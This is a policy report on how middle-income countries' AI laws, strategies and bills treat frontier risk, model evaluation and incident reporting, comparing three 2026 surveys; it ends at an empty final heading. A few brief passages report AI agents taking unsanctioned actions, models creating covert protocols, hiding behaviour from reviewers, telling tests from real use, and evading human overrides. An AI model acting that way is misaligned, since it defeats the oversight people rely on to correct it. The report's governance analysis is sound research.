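# What middle-income countries' national AI plans say and omit about safety and evaluation

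## Which countries and documents are covered, and what a safety provision would contain

A national AI plan is any government document that sets policy on artificial intelligence (AI), whether a strategy, a policy, a guideline, a bill or a law. Many middle-income countries now have at least one. Much of the content concerns the benefits of AI, such as access to computing power, skills, tools that work in local languages and a domestic industry. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so every other government also faces the safety problem of managing products made abroad by firms it does not license. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, treat this as a problem shared by all the jurisdictions they studied, rich and poor.

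The difficulty arises because a general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and other firms build products on it. During training, the developer fixes most of what the model can do, and every product built on it inherits those abilities, including harmful ones. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate it. If it can, users can generate it wherever the model is available. A health ministry that inspects one hospital chatbot will learn little about what the underlying model could do when others use it.

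A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Frontier risk is severe harm arising from what the most capable models can do, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. Finding out whether a model poses these risks requires a model evaluation, which measures what the model can do or how it behaves. Several richer states have an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests models or develops methods for testing them. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

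### The countries

Each July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person. "Middle-income" covers two of these groups, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the ranges for the year to June 2027, based on income per person in 2025, as $1,176 to $4,635 for lower-middle-income countries and $4,636 to $14,375 for upper-middle-income countries.

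This report covers seven main countries. India, Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle income in the World Bank's July 2026 list, *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026). Brazil, Peru and South Africa remain upper-middle income, since they were in that group in the previous year's list and are not among the six countries that changed group this July. Vietnam is among the six, having moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes the move to exports that grew by more than 15% in both 2024 and 2025. Vietnam therefore passed its AI law as a lower-middle-income country and now applies it as an upper-middle-income one. Of the other relevant countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Colombia are upper-middle income, and Egypt and Pakistan are lower-middle income.

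Income per person is only a rough guide to what a state can do about AI. India and Kenya are in the same income group, but India's government can draw on a much larger economy and technology industry.

China is also upper-middle income, but it is not one of the cases because it has its own frontier developers and can set terms for them directly, so its rules address a different problem. Chile, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates share the cases' problem of having no frontier developer, but they are high-income. They are useful only as comparisons, mainly for separating the effects of poverty from the effects of having no frontier developer. South Korea has binding risk-assessment duties that apply to AI companies across the economy, while Chile has only proposals.

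### What each type of document can compel

Courts or regulators can enforce binding law against those it applies to. Soft law is official guidance that creates no legal duty. Most of these documents are easy to classify as one or the other, though their titles can be misleading.

A strategy or policy sets out aims and usually divides the work among ministries. A minister may have to answer to Cabinet for a missed target, but a company that ignores the strategy has broken no rule. Guidelines are aimed more directly at companies and give advice on matters such as testing and disclosure. They can gain some force indirectly, for example if a ministry writes them into its purchasing contracts. A bill, however strict its wording, binds nobody until the legislature passes it. The distinction matters here because Schwab and colleagues found that the strictest drafting on risk assessment in Kenya,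 Nigeria and Brazil was in bills.

Even an enacted law may leave details undecided. Vietnam's National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026 and sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. A high-risk system is one that a law places under stricter duties because of where people use it, for example in health or credit. In Vietnam, such a system must pass a conformity assessment, in which its supplier or an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements, before anyone puts it into service. But the law leaves the details of classification to the Government and the list of high-risk systems to the Prime Minister.

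Those details came later, in documents that are binding because the law authorises them. The Government issued Decree 142 on 30 April. Among other things, it added a 72-hour deadline for preliminary reports of urgent incidents, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The Prime Minister issued the list of high-risk systems on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The list took effect on 15 August and covers 46 systems in six sectors, 31 of them in transport, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Companies therefore had high-risk duties for five and a half months before the official list of the systems covered took effect.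 The law also provides for softer documents: a national strategy, which the Prime Minister must review at least every three years, and an ethics framework that the State only "encourages" people to apply.

A rule's coverage depends on its definitions as much as on its legal force. A provider develops a model or system or puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it in its own work. The Vietnamese law splits the provider's role between a "developer", who builds or trains the technology, and a "provider", who markets a system under its own name. If a Hanoi firm sells a credit-scoring tool built on an American model, the firm is the provider and carries most of the duties. The American company is a developer, with obligations when incidents occur and few others. The decree likewise requires providers to classify systems, and they consider a model only as a component of a particular system,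 as index.vn notes.

A country can also have binding AI rules without an AI statute. In Brazil, a 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice (CNJ) governs how courts use AI, and a 2026 resolution of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Both are enforceable, but neither applies to the companies that build models. Brazil's general AI bill would apply much more broadly. The Senate approved it unanimously in December 2024, but in August 2026 it was still waiting for a rapporteur's opinion in the Chamber of Deputies, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the elections.

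South Africa currently has no AI policy. The government published a draft for comment on 10 April 2026, but sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal because the reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal notice to 12 June. According to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026), a new draft should reach Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. In late November the officials redrafting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief its members (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*,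 2026).

The table gives the main documents. Where the latest firm information on a bill is some months old, the last column carries its date.

| Country | Document | Date | Type | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill No. 2338/2023 | Senate approval 10 December 2024 | Bill | No force; before the Chamber of Deputies (August 2026) |
| Brazil | CNJ Resolution No. 615 | 2025 | Resolution | Binding, on courts only |
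| Brazil | TSE Resolution No. 23.755 | 2026 | Resolution | Binding, on election material only |
| India | India AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | Guideline | Soft law |
| Kenya | National AI Strategy 2025–2030 | March 2025 | Strategy | Soft law |
| Kenya | AI Bill | 2026 | Bill | No force; not enacted (30 July 2026) |
| Nigeria | Digital Economy Bill | 2025 | Bill | No force; not enacted (30 July 2026) |
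| Peru | Law No. 31814 | July 2023 | Law | Binding |
| Peru | Supreme Decree No. 115-2025-PCM | September 2025 | Decree under Law 31814 | Binding |
| South Africa | Draft National AI Policy | 10 April 2026 | Draft policy | No force; withdrawn, redraft under way |
| Vietnam | Law No. 134/2025/QH15 | 10 December 2025 | Law | Binding since 1 March 2026; existing systems have until March or September 2027 |
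| Vietnam | Decree No. 142/2026/ND-CP | 30 April 2026 | Decree | Binding since 1 May 2026 |
| Vietnam | Decision No. 33/2026/QD-TTg | 30 June 2026 | Decision listing high-risk systems | Binding since 15 August 2026 |

### What a working provision contains

Legal force is not enough to make a provision work. A binding article can be so vague that nobody could break it, while a careful guideline may at least tell a willing company what to do. A working provision names who acts, what triggers the duty, by when, to what standard, and what follows from failure. These five elements apply to each of four functions:

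- Frontier risk. The developer of a model above a stated level of capability assesses it for specified dangers before offering it in the country, and sends the assessment to a named authority. If it does not, the authority can restrict the model's sale or use.
- Evaluation. A named party tests the model or system before release, and again after significant changes, against a published method and pass mark. Conformity assessment can satisfy this for a particular product, but it may involve no measurement of what the underlying model can do.
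- Incident reporting. A provider or deployer notifies a named authority within a fixed time of a serious incident, an event in which an AI system causes death, serious injury, major disruption or a serious breach of rights. A better provision also covers the near miss, which could have become a serious incident but caused no such harm. The report has to follow a set form, and there is a penalty for hiding the event.
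- Testing capacity. Here the duty falls on the state itself. A law or budget gives a named body the staff, money and access to models that it needs to run specified kinds of test by a given date, and the body answers to parliament or an auditor if it cannot.

This test is stricter than the one Schwab and colleagues used to decide what to count. They required an evaluation provision to direct an identified actor to measure or check something specified. A requirement for an annual audit did not qualify if it didn't specify what the audit would examine. They recorded other features, such as timing and consequences, separately. Their test suits a survey of what exists, but a clause with no deadline or penalty could pass it and change nothing in practice.

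Take an invented clause on evaluation:

> Before first supplying an AI model to a public hospital, and within 30 days of any major update, the supplier shall have a registered laboratory test it against the Ministry of Health's patient-safety standard. No public hospital may pay a supplier that has not filed a passing result.

The clause places the duty on the supplier. A first sale or a major update triggers it, the deadlines are clear, and the ministry's standard defines a pass. The penalty is loss of payment, which gives the government leverage over foreign developers because it controls what its hospitals buy, even though it has no licence to revoke. However, suppliers will argue over what counts as a "major" update, and the clause works only if there is a competent laboratory to register. It also doesn't address frontier risk, since a model could pass every patient-safety test and still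 help someone build a weapon.

If the drafters had instead written that "AI models used in health care should undergo rigorous and regular testing", a search for "testing" would find the sentence, but no one would be required to do any. This is a mention without an assignment, which differs from silence, where the document does not raise the issue at all. A mention shows that officials were aware of the issue and gives a later regulation something to build on, whereas silence may mean that nobody thought of it or that someone decided against it.

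Vietnam's law contains examples of each. Article 4 makes it a principle that people keep the ability to control and intervene in "all decisions and behaviors of AI systems", but does not say who must ensure this. Article 14 assigns the task to the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but the law assigns it to nobody for other systems. The law does not mention testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities. It refers to general-purpose models only twice, both times as technology for the State to develop.

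It is harder than it looks to establish that a country has no provision on a subject. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after searching a jurisdiction's official sources with a fixed set of terms and checking the result with an outside expert. Even then, they did not claim that no such provision existed anywhere in its law. They also left out defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their rules. Vietnam's law likewise exempts activities exclusively for defence, security and cryptography. A public document that doesn't mention AI-assisted weapons is therefore weak evidence that the government has no position on them.

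## What surveys across many countries have found

Three studies from 2026 compare how governments deal with AI risk across many countries. Schwab and colleagues count provisions in laws and policy documents. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) assesses how prominent safety is in African governments' speeches and strategies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) checks 24 countries for public evidence of laws, institutions and safety work. Of the seven main countries, only South Africa is in all three samples. Peru appears only in Schwab and colleagues' survey, and Vietnam only in the World Internet Conference's.

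### How much of the text is binding

Schwab and colleagues reviewed twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026, counting the European Union as one. None hosts a frontier developer, and six are middle-income: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. The researchers read official texts and did not accept summaries or news reports as evidence.

The researchers counted a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it contained provisions aimed at risks specific to such models. Addressing either loss of control or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was enough on its own. The researchers then extracted provisions in four areas: assessment of severe, society-wide risks; evaluation; prohibitions and the monitoring that goes with them; and serious-incident reporting. A language model proposed most of the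 codings, a researcher checked each one against the source, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

One survey of twenty jurisdictions found 382 provisions in 101 documents and recorded 205 confirmed absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil has 18, together just over half. Ten of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The most common kind of provision, a third of the total, is a recommendation from a body with no power to enforce it.

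A country's overall power is a poor guide to these results. Schwab and colleagues also scored the jurisdictions they studied, except the EU, on factors such as economic size, military strength, computing infrastructure and diplomatic reach. Japan ranked third, but none of its 25 provisions is binding. Brazil ranked twelfth. Peru ranked second from last and has a binding criminal statute.

The table gives the results for the six middle-income countries. Each entry describes the strongest document the researchers found in that area. "General" means the document applies across sectors, and "sectoral" means it covers only one field, such as the courts or finance.

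| Country | Severe-risk assessment | Evaluation | Prohibitions and monitoring | Incident reporting | Binding provisions in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Sectoral | Sectoral | General | Sectoral | 18, in three instruments |
| India | Sectoral | General | General | General | 1, in rules for online intermediaries |
| Kenya | General | General | General | General | None |
| Nigeria | General (bill only) | General (bill only) | None | None | None |
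| Peru | None | None | General | None | Yes, in a criminal statute |
| South Africa | None | None | None | None | None |

Nothing in Kenya's row is binding, although the row looks the most complete. It is based on a national strategy, a code of practice and a bill that parliament has not passed. The entries also don't show how many provisions they represent. Kenya's entry for incident reporting represents only one, a commitment to set up a channel that does not exist yet.

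Brazil has much more binding law, but its three instruments cover only criminal law, the courts and elections. Its only binding provisions on evaluation and incident reporting are in the National Council of Justice resolution on AI in the courts. Schwab and colleagues count that resolution as binding, although their reference list labels it "soft law". The label looks like a mistake, since the courts must follow the resolution. If the label were right, Brazil would have no binding provisions in either area.

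Three of the four cells in Peru's row are empty even though the country's AI law and decree are binding, probably because the survey counts only provisions tied to general-purpose AI, while the Peruvian texts regulate AI more broadly. The same test excluded the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, because it addresses AI systems in general. An empty cell therefore means that the researchers found no provision directed at general-purpose models, though the country may still have plenty of AI law.

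Schwab and colleagues based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why the EU covers them most completely. They also logged one record for each section of a document, so a high count can result from long documents as easily as from strong duties. A dozen documents qualified only because they define generative AI by what it produces, which may have skewed the results towards rules on outputs, but the pattern held when the researchers reran the main analysis without them. Outsiders can download the list of documents but have to request the coding of each provision to check individual judgements.

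### What African governments emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan tried to measure governments' concern about risks, which can precede legislation. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with national AI strategies and policy frameworks. Their paper gives the number of countries with strategies as twelve in the introduction and thirteen in the method section. The results table lists thirteen, plus the African Union.

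Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full because they judged the collection too small and too varied for computer analysis. They assessed the strategies for overall tone, emphasis on development, prominence of safety and amount of institutional detail. Safety here includes ethics, governance and risk management in general.

Every strategy scored "High" on development, but safety scores varied. Nigeria and Morocco scored "High" on safety, Kenya, Ethiopia, Ghana and Rwanda scored "Med-High", and South Africa scored "Medium". The other six countries scored "Low". The institutional detail score is less informative because every country except Mauritania received the same one.

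Where the documents do discuss safety, they mostly discuss harms that are already happening, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy violations, weak cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. In both the strategies and the speeches, they found little sustained attention to "structural" risks, which include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the erosion of democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

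This finding seems broadly right, but the paper's conclusion goes further than its evidence. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that governments seemingly give structural risks no attention at all. Yet they also report that Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which look very much like the dependency and concentrated power that they class as structural. Their categories also don't match frontier risks exactly. Loss of control would count as structural, but the paper has no separate result for AI-assisted weapons, so it cannot show how often governments raise them.

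The ratings would be hard to reproduce. Iluobe and Selvan describe each measure but give no rule for separating "Medium" from "High", and they don't list the strategies they read. They also report no check of whether two readers would agree. They acknowledge that governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can deliver, and that language barriers kept some speeches out of the collection.

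The type of document also affects the score. Ethiopia scored "Med-High" for its strategy but "Low" for its speeches. Ministers tailor their speeches to the audience, and they are unlikely to dwell on risk at an investment conference.

### Readiness by income group

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that holds an annual conference in Wuzhen, China, published its report in November. The writing group came from the Conference, Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. One of the three co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, as well as foreign organisations such as the British Standards Institution.

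China is one of the 24 countries in the assessment, so a mostly Chinese team was partly grading its own government, with input from companies regulated by that government. This is reason to treat the Chinese results with some care. This concern matters less for the other countries, especially as the team published its scoring rules and produced no overall scores or rankings.

The method is more mechanical than Iluobe and Selvan's. For each country, the researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires developers to report incidents. They combined the answers into 22 indicators and graded each one S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. An S or A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements". The assessment covers laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and records of enforcement and other action from January 2024 onwards.

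Countries did best on formal institutions. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting AI standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. Only about a fifth had them for controlling the deployment of risky systems, for example through licensing, access limits or powers to suspend a system.

The results by income group are as follows:

- The thirteen high-income countries were the best prepared overall.
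- The eight upper-middle-income countries were Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam. They had made progress on institutions and on monitoring risks. They were weaker on assigning responsibility when something goes wrong, and on international cooperation and training.
- The three lower-middle- or low-income countries were Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Their overall level was similar to the upper-middle-income group's, and both groups were well below the high-income countries. Their weaknesses were more pronounced in technical safety and evaluation, and again in assigning responsibility.

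The similarity between the two poorer groups supports few conclusions. Technical safety and evaluation has four indicators, so the three-country group received only twelve grades in that area, and changing one of them moves the group's result by eight percentage points. A third of those grades belong to India, which is hardly a typical lower-middle-income country. The upper-middle-income group includes China, which has its own frontier developers and binding rules for generative AI, so the group's average probably overstates how well countries like Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam do.

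Some of the grading rules are also generous. On laws and policies, a country gets a B for submitting an AI bill to its legislature. If a regulator has also opened an investigation into a specific AI product, the country gets an A, which counts as having stable arrangements, even if it has passed no AI law. A country with an official strategy and a set of ethical principles but no bill gets a C.

The gap between rich and poor countries is harder to reconcile with Schwab and colleagues' results, where Brazil has eighteen binding provisions and Japan has none. The results differ because the World Internet Conference gives credit for many things besides legal duties, including safety research, public testing tools, certification schemes and the safety documents that domestic companies publish about their models. Most of these cost money, and some require an AI industry. A government with no major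 developer at home will struggle to score well on these, however good its laws are. Richer countries therefore have more resources and institutions for managing AI risk, but they don't necessarily impose more legal duties.

### Why the studies disagree about Nigeria and South Africa

Iluobe and Selvan give Nigeria's AI strategy the top rating for safety, citing its formal framework for assessing risks and its explicit risk categories. Schwab and colleagues include only one Nigerian document in their dataset, the unenacted Digital Economy Bill, so a reader who saw only their summary could easily conclude that Nigeria has no AI strategy.

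Schwab and colleagues don't explain the absence of Nigeria's strategy. Vague wording cannot be the reason, because they waived their usual requirement that a document direct someone to do something when they assessed national strategies. But a strategy still had to define general-purpose AI or address its particular risks. Nigeria's probably failed that test because it treats AI as one broad technology, even though it sorts AI risks carefully.

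Under this rule, Kenya's strategy counts because it is in Schwab and colleagues' dataset and defines a form of general-purpose AI. Nigeria's does not count, although Iluobe and Selvan rated it slightly higher on safety.

Iluobe and Selvan looked at strategies, frameworks and public statements, and gave Nigeria no credit in their ratings for a bill that would place mandatory duties on providers. The two studies agree more than they first appear to, although each leaves out the document the other relies on. Nigeria's government has thought about AI risk in some detail, but this has not yet placed anyone under a legal duty.

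How to interpret the surveys' results for South Africa depends mainly on the dates and legal status of its documents. Schwab and colleagues excluded withdrawn documents, and the only South African candidate they found was the withdrawn draft policy, so all four of the country's cells are empty. Iluobe and Selvan rated South Africa's strategy "Medium" on safety and its speeches "Medium-High". They used documents publicly available in mid-2026 but don't identify the South African strategy they rated. It may have been the withdrawn draft, which no longer had any official standing, or an earlier document, in which case the rating is little help in assessing the draft.

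Under the World Internet Conference's rules, South Africa's draft AI policy could not count as a current national strategy. But it could still earn the country some credit for public participation, even though it lasted only sixteen days. One of the 130 questions, as worded, is whether a government has consulted the public on AI policy since 2024, and South Africa published the draft for comment.

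A company that wants to know its legal duties in Nigeria or South Africa should start with Schwab and colleagues, then check for the broader AI, data-protection and sectoral rules that their test excludes. Ministers' speeches are more useful for guessing what a future South African policy will contain, though they are weak evidence of what officials will draft.

### What these surveys cannot show

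None of the three studies can establish whether companies and public bodies follow the rules. Schwab and colleagues recorded what documents require, which their own interviews show can be a misleading guide to practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though it has no legal force. Conversely, companies may ignore a binding article that a regulator never enforces. The researchers conducted interviews only for Canada, Chile and Japan. For the six middle-income countries they had written comments from experts, which are more useful for finding missing documents than for learning what happens in practice.

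The World Internet Conference's assessment comes closest to measuring practice, because several of its questions require a public record of an investigation, an emergency exercise or a response to an incident, though a single example is often enough. The researchers answered "No" whenever they found no evidence in their listed sources, but warned that a measure might still exist. This disadvantages governments that don't publish what they do. There was very little practice to find in Vietnam, because its AI law had been in force for only six months when the assessment closed.

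Staffing and funding are also poorly measured. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 bodies with some role in governing AI and found that 48% have enforcement powers, but did not record whether those bodies have the specialists, money or technical skill to use them. The World Internet Conference asks whether a government has published a dedicated budget for AI governance, but not how large it is. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, warn that comparisons of governments' policy aims become superficial without data on computing infrastructure, skills and institutions. They are right that two countries with nearly identical rules may differ greatly in their ability to apply them.

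The samples also leave out many countries, and Colombia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Pakistan are in none of the three. Iluobe and Selvan note that most African states have no AI strategy, so the governments they studied are the more engaged ones, and the continent as a whole probably pays less attention to safety than their ratings suggest.

Neither Schwab and colleagues nor Iluobe and Selvan include Vietnam in their samples, so no count of individual provisions covers its AI law, one of the few broad ones in force in a middle-income country. Adding the law might not change the count much, since it places no duties on general-purpose models as such and much of it might fail Schwab and colleagues' test.

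## How the plans treat frontier and catastrophic risk

Vietnam's AI law places no duties on general-purpose models because it sorts AI by how people use it, which is the usual method. Schwab and colleagues found that the EU's category of high-risk systems had spread widely, but that no other government in their sample had adopted by name the EU's separate category for general-purpose models.

### Sorting by use

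The drafters define a few risk tiers, mostly by the field in which people use a system and the harm it could do there. The supplier determines its product's tier, and the law applies the serious duties to the top tier.

In Vietnam, providers classify their own systems before putting them into service. The criteria in Article 9 are the system's effect on rights, safety and security, its sector, and its number of users and scale of impact, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The provider of a high-risk system must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology, pass a conformity assessment, manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can intervene. A system is medium risk if people might not realize they are dealing with AI, and the duties attached to it are mostly to tell them. All other systems are low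 risk.

Suppose a foreign company offers a general chatbot in Vietnam, built on a model that could give a novice real help with making a biological weapon. The company would probably classify the chatbot as medium risk and label its output. If a second company built a medical tool on the same model and that tool counted as high-risk, its assessment would focus on risks to patients. Neither company would have to check whether the model could help someone make a weapon, even though the model had that ability before either product existed.

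The law's wording could cover more than this. Article 9 defines a high-risk system as one "capable of causing significant harm" to life, health or national security, among other things, and a chatbot that helps people make weapons seems to fit that definition. But the Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems is organized by sector. The Prime Minister could add the most capable general-purpose systems to the list without amending the law. The Government would then also need to specify a test for dangerous capabilities, because the duties in Article 14 don't include one.

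Vietnamese officials considered regulating models directly. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a 2025 draft set basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models posing systemic risk. MLex reported in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* that a later draft cut the duties for general-purpose models and dropped registration for foreign providers. The final law has three risk levels, down from four in an earlier draft, and no fines based on revenue, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). It also has no tier for models. The cuts look like part of a wider effort to make the law easier on companies, though this reporting doesn't establish the motive.

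### Sorting by capability

The alternative is to attach duties to any model with a certain measurable property, however people later use it. The usual property is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Developers can estimate this before release, and it has tended to rise with capability.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. South Korea's Enforcement Decree sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A common rule of thumb for estimating the figure is:

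training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens has a training compute of about 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^25 operations. This is three times the EU threshold and less than a third of the Korean one.

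| Rules | What triggers duties | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25, or designation | The developer must assess and test the model for systemic risk |
| South Korea's Framework Act and decree | Training compute of 10^26, or designation | The compute threshold does not bring the model into scope |
| Vietnam's AI law | Sector, users and scale of each system | No duty on the model; providers classify each product |
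| India's guidelines | Existing law in each sector | No duty on the model |

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so neither threshold marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. A newer model below 10^26 could therefore be more capable than an older one above it. The EU and South Korea also allow authorities to designate a model, so they need not rely on training compute alone.

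A threshold also determines only which developers have duties, so the law still has to specify which dangers they must look for. Korea's Framework Act names no catastrophic danger, according to Schwab and colleagues, so a developer above the threshold could assess its model without considering weapons. The EU's detailed list of dangers includes weapons and loss of control, but it is in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it.

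The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) recommend that regulators in each sector govern applications of AI, and that India "not ... regulate the underlying technology itself". Regulating by use makes sense for a bank's lending software, since the harm depends on how the bank uses it and the central bank already supervises the bank. It works badly when the danger doesn't pass through a regulated business, such as when someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack.

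### Loss of control

The Indian committee took loss of control more seriously than its general approach might suggest, listing it among six main categories of risk. It warned that advanced systems "may create covert protocols" or work together in ways that amplify security problems. It recommended human approval at critical decision points, so that a person can review or override an output before it does harm. For systems that act too fast for this, such as those used in algorithmic trading, the committee suggested automatic circuit breakers. It also wanted regular monitoring, testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors.

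These safeguards apply mainly to the organisation running the system. They would help a broker whose trading software behaved unpredictably, but would do less against a model that had learned to hide what it was doing, because a human reviewer might see nothing wrong. Someone would have to examine the model itself, which has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The committee's recommendations are also soft law, including the one that begins with "Require".

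Article 7 of Vietnam's AI law bans "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the human oversight and control mechanisms that the law provides for. The ban clearly applies if a company switches off an override to save money. It is much less clear whether it applies if a model evades the override without anyone intending it to, because the model is not a legal person and its developer may not have obstructed anything. The duty to design for human intervention would be a better basis for action, but it covers only high-risk systems.

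Vietnam has also tried to keep control of AI through infrastructure. Article 16 of the *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025*, as translated by LuatVietnam (2025), requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure, partly to ensure "controllability". The Prime Minister decides which applications this covers. Local operators could more easily shut down an application on their own servers, but they could not control copies of the same model running abroad.

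### Weapons and cyberattacks

India's six categories of risk include national security, with examples such as lethal autonomous weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The committee's categories do not mention the separate risk that a chatbot could teach someone to make a pathogen.

This was already a practical concern for developers when the committee was working. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. India's Press Information Bureau (2025) summarised the guidelines in December, and its examples of risk were bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency, which are serious problems but not frontier risks.

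Vietnam's law doesn't name weapons in its list of prohibited acts. It does ban anyone from developing, supplying or using an AI system for the purpose of breaking the law, which would cover a person who used a chatbot to make a nerve agent. The ban probably wouldn't cover the chatbot's developer, who built the product for other purposes.

Most bans elsewhere also apply to uses of AI. Of the 127 prohibitions Schwab and colleagues counted in their sample, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Testers can look for a capability before a model is released, but authorities can act on a use only after someone has attempted it. The researchers compared the prohibitions with the dangers named in an international campaign for AI "red lines" and found one prohibition on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking capability. No prohibition specifies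 the level of capability at which it applies. Defence and national security law, which the survey left out, may be stricter.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The Indian committee also lists "systemic risks". Its examples are disruptions to the AI supply chain through market concentration, geopolitical instability and regulatory changes, so it was worried about losing access to AI. The EU's AI Act uses the term quite differently, for risks that come from the high-impact capabilities of the most capable models.

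India's concern is legitimate, since a country that relies on foreign models should plan for losing access to them. But India and the EU use the term "systemic risk" differently, which can mislead readers. If both promised to assess systemic risk, India could fulfil its promise by studying its chip imports.

The committee wanted India's future risk framework to be "based on empirical evidence of harm". It concluded that a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks", and left new laws on emerging risks and capabilities to the long-term part of its action plan. Waiting for evidence is sensible with common harms such as fraud, where officials can count cases and adjust the rules, but the first clear evidence of a rare catastrophic risk may be the catastrophe itself. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too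 early may entrench ineffective measures and those that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose ministry set up the drafting committee, wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* three months after the guidelines came out. In it he described "dangerous capability thresholds" as one of several practical approaches to reducing severe failures, but India has not adopted one. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria also nominated experts to the report's advisory panel, so their governments had direct access to the same evidence.

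### Pending bills and regional texts

Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria would each require providers to assess severe risks, according to Schwab and colleagues. Kenya's bill would also create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. No binding rule in force in the three countries requires model developers to assess such risks.

In the survey, Brazil and Kenya are among the seven jurisdictions with provisions for assessment before release. All of Kenya's provisions and half of Brazil's are in bills that have not passed. Only the EU's pre-release provisions name loss of control, and only the EU's and Singapore's name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Brazilian and Kenyan bills would therefore make providers assess severe risks before release without naming either danger in those provisions. A provider could plausibly comply with a report that concentrated on fundamental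 rights.

It is less clear how the two African strategies treat these risks. Nigeria's is absent from the survey, which suggests that the researchers found nothing in it on loss of control or these weapons. Kenya's expresses concern about foreign platforms, but the concern is about dependence on them.

Regional organisations have also published non-binding AI strategies and guides. The African Union published its Continental AI Strategy in 2024. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members include Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia, published a guide on AI governance and ethics in the same year and an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025. National drafters can borrow from these texts, but developers face no penalty for ignoring them. Iluobe and Selvan found that the African Union, like national governments, paid little sustained attention to structural risks.

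### Who must assess severe risks, and who sees the results

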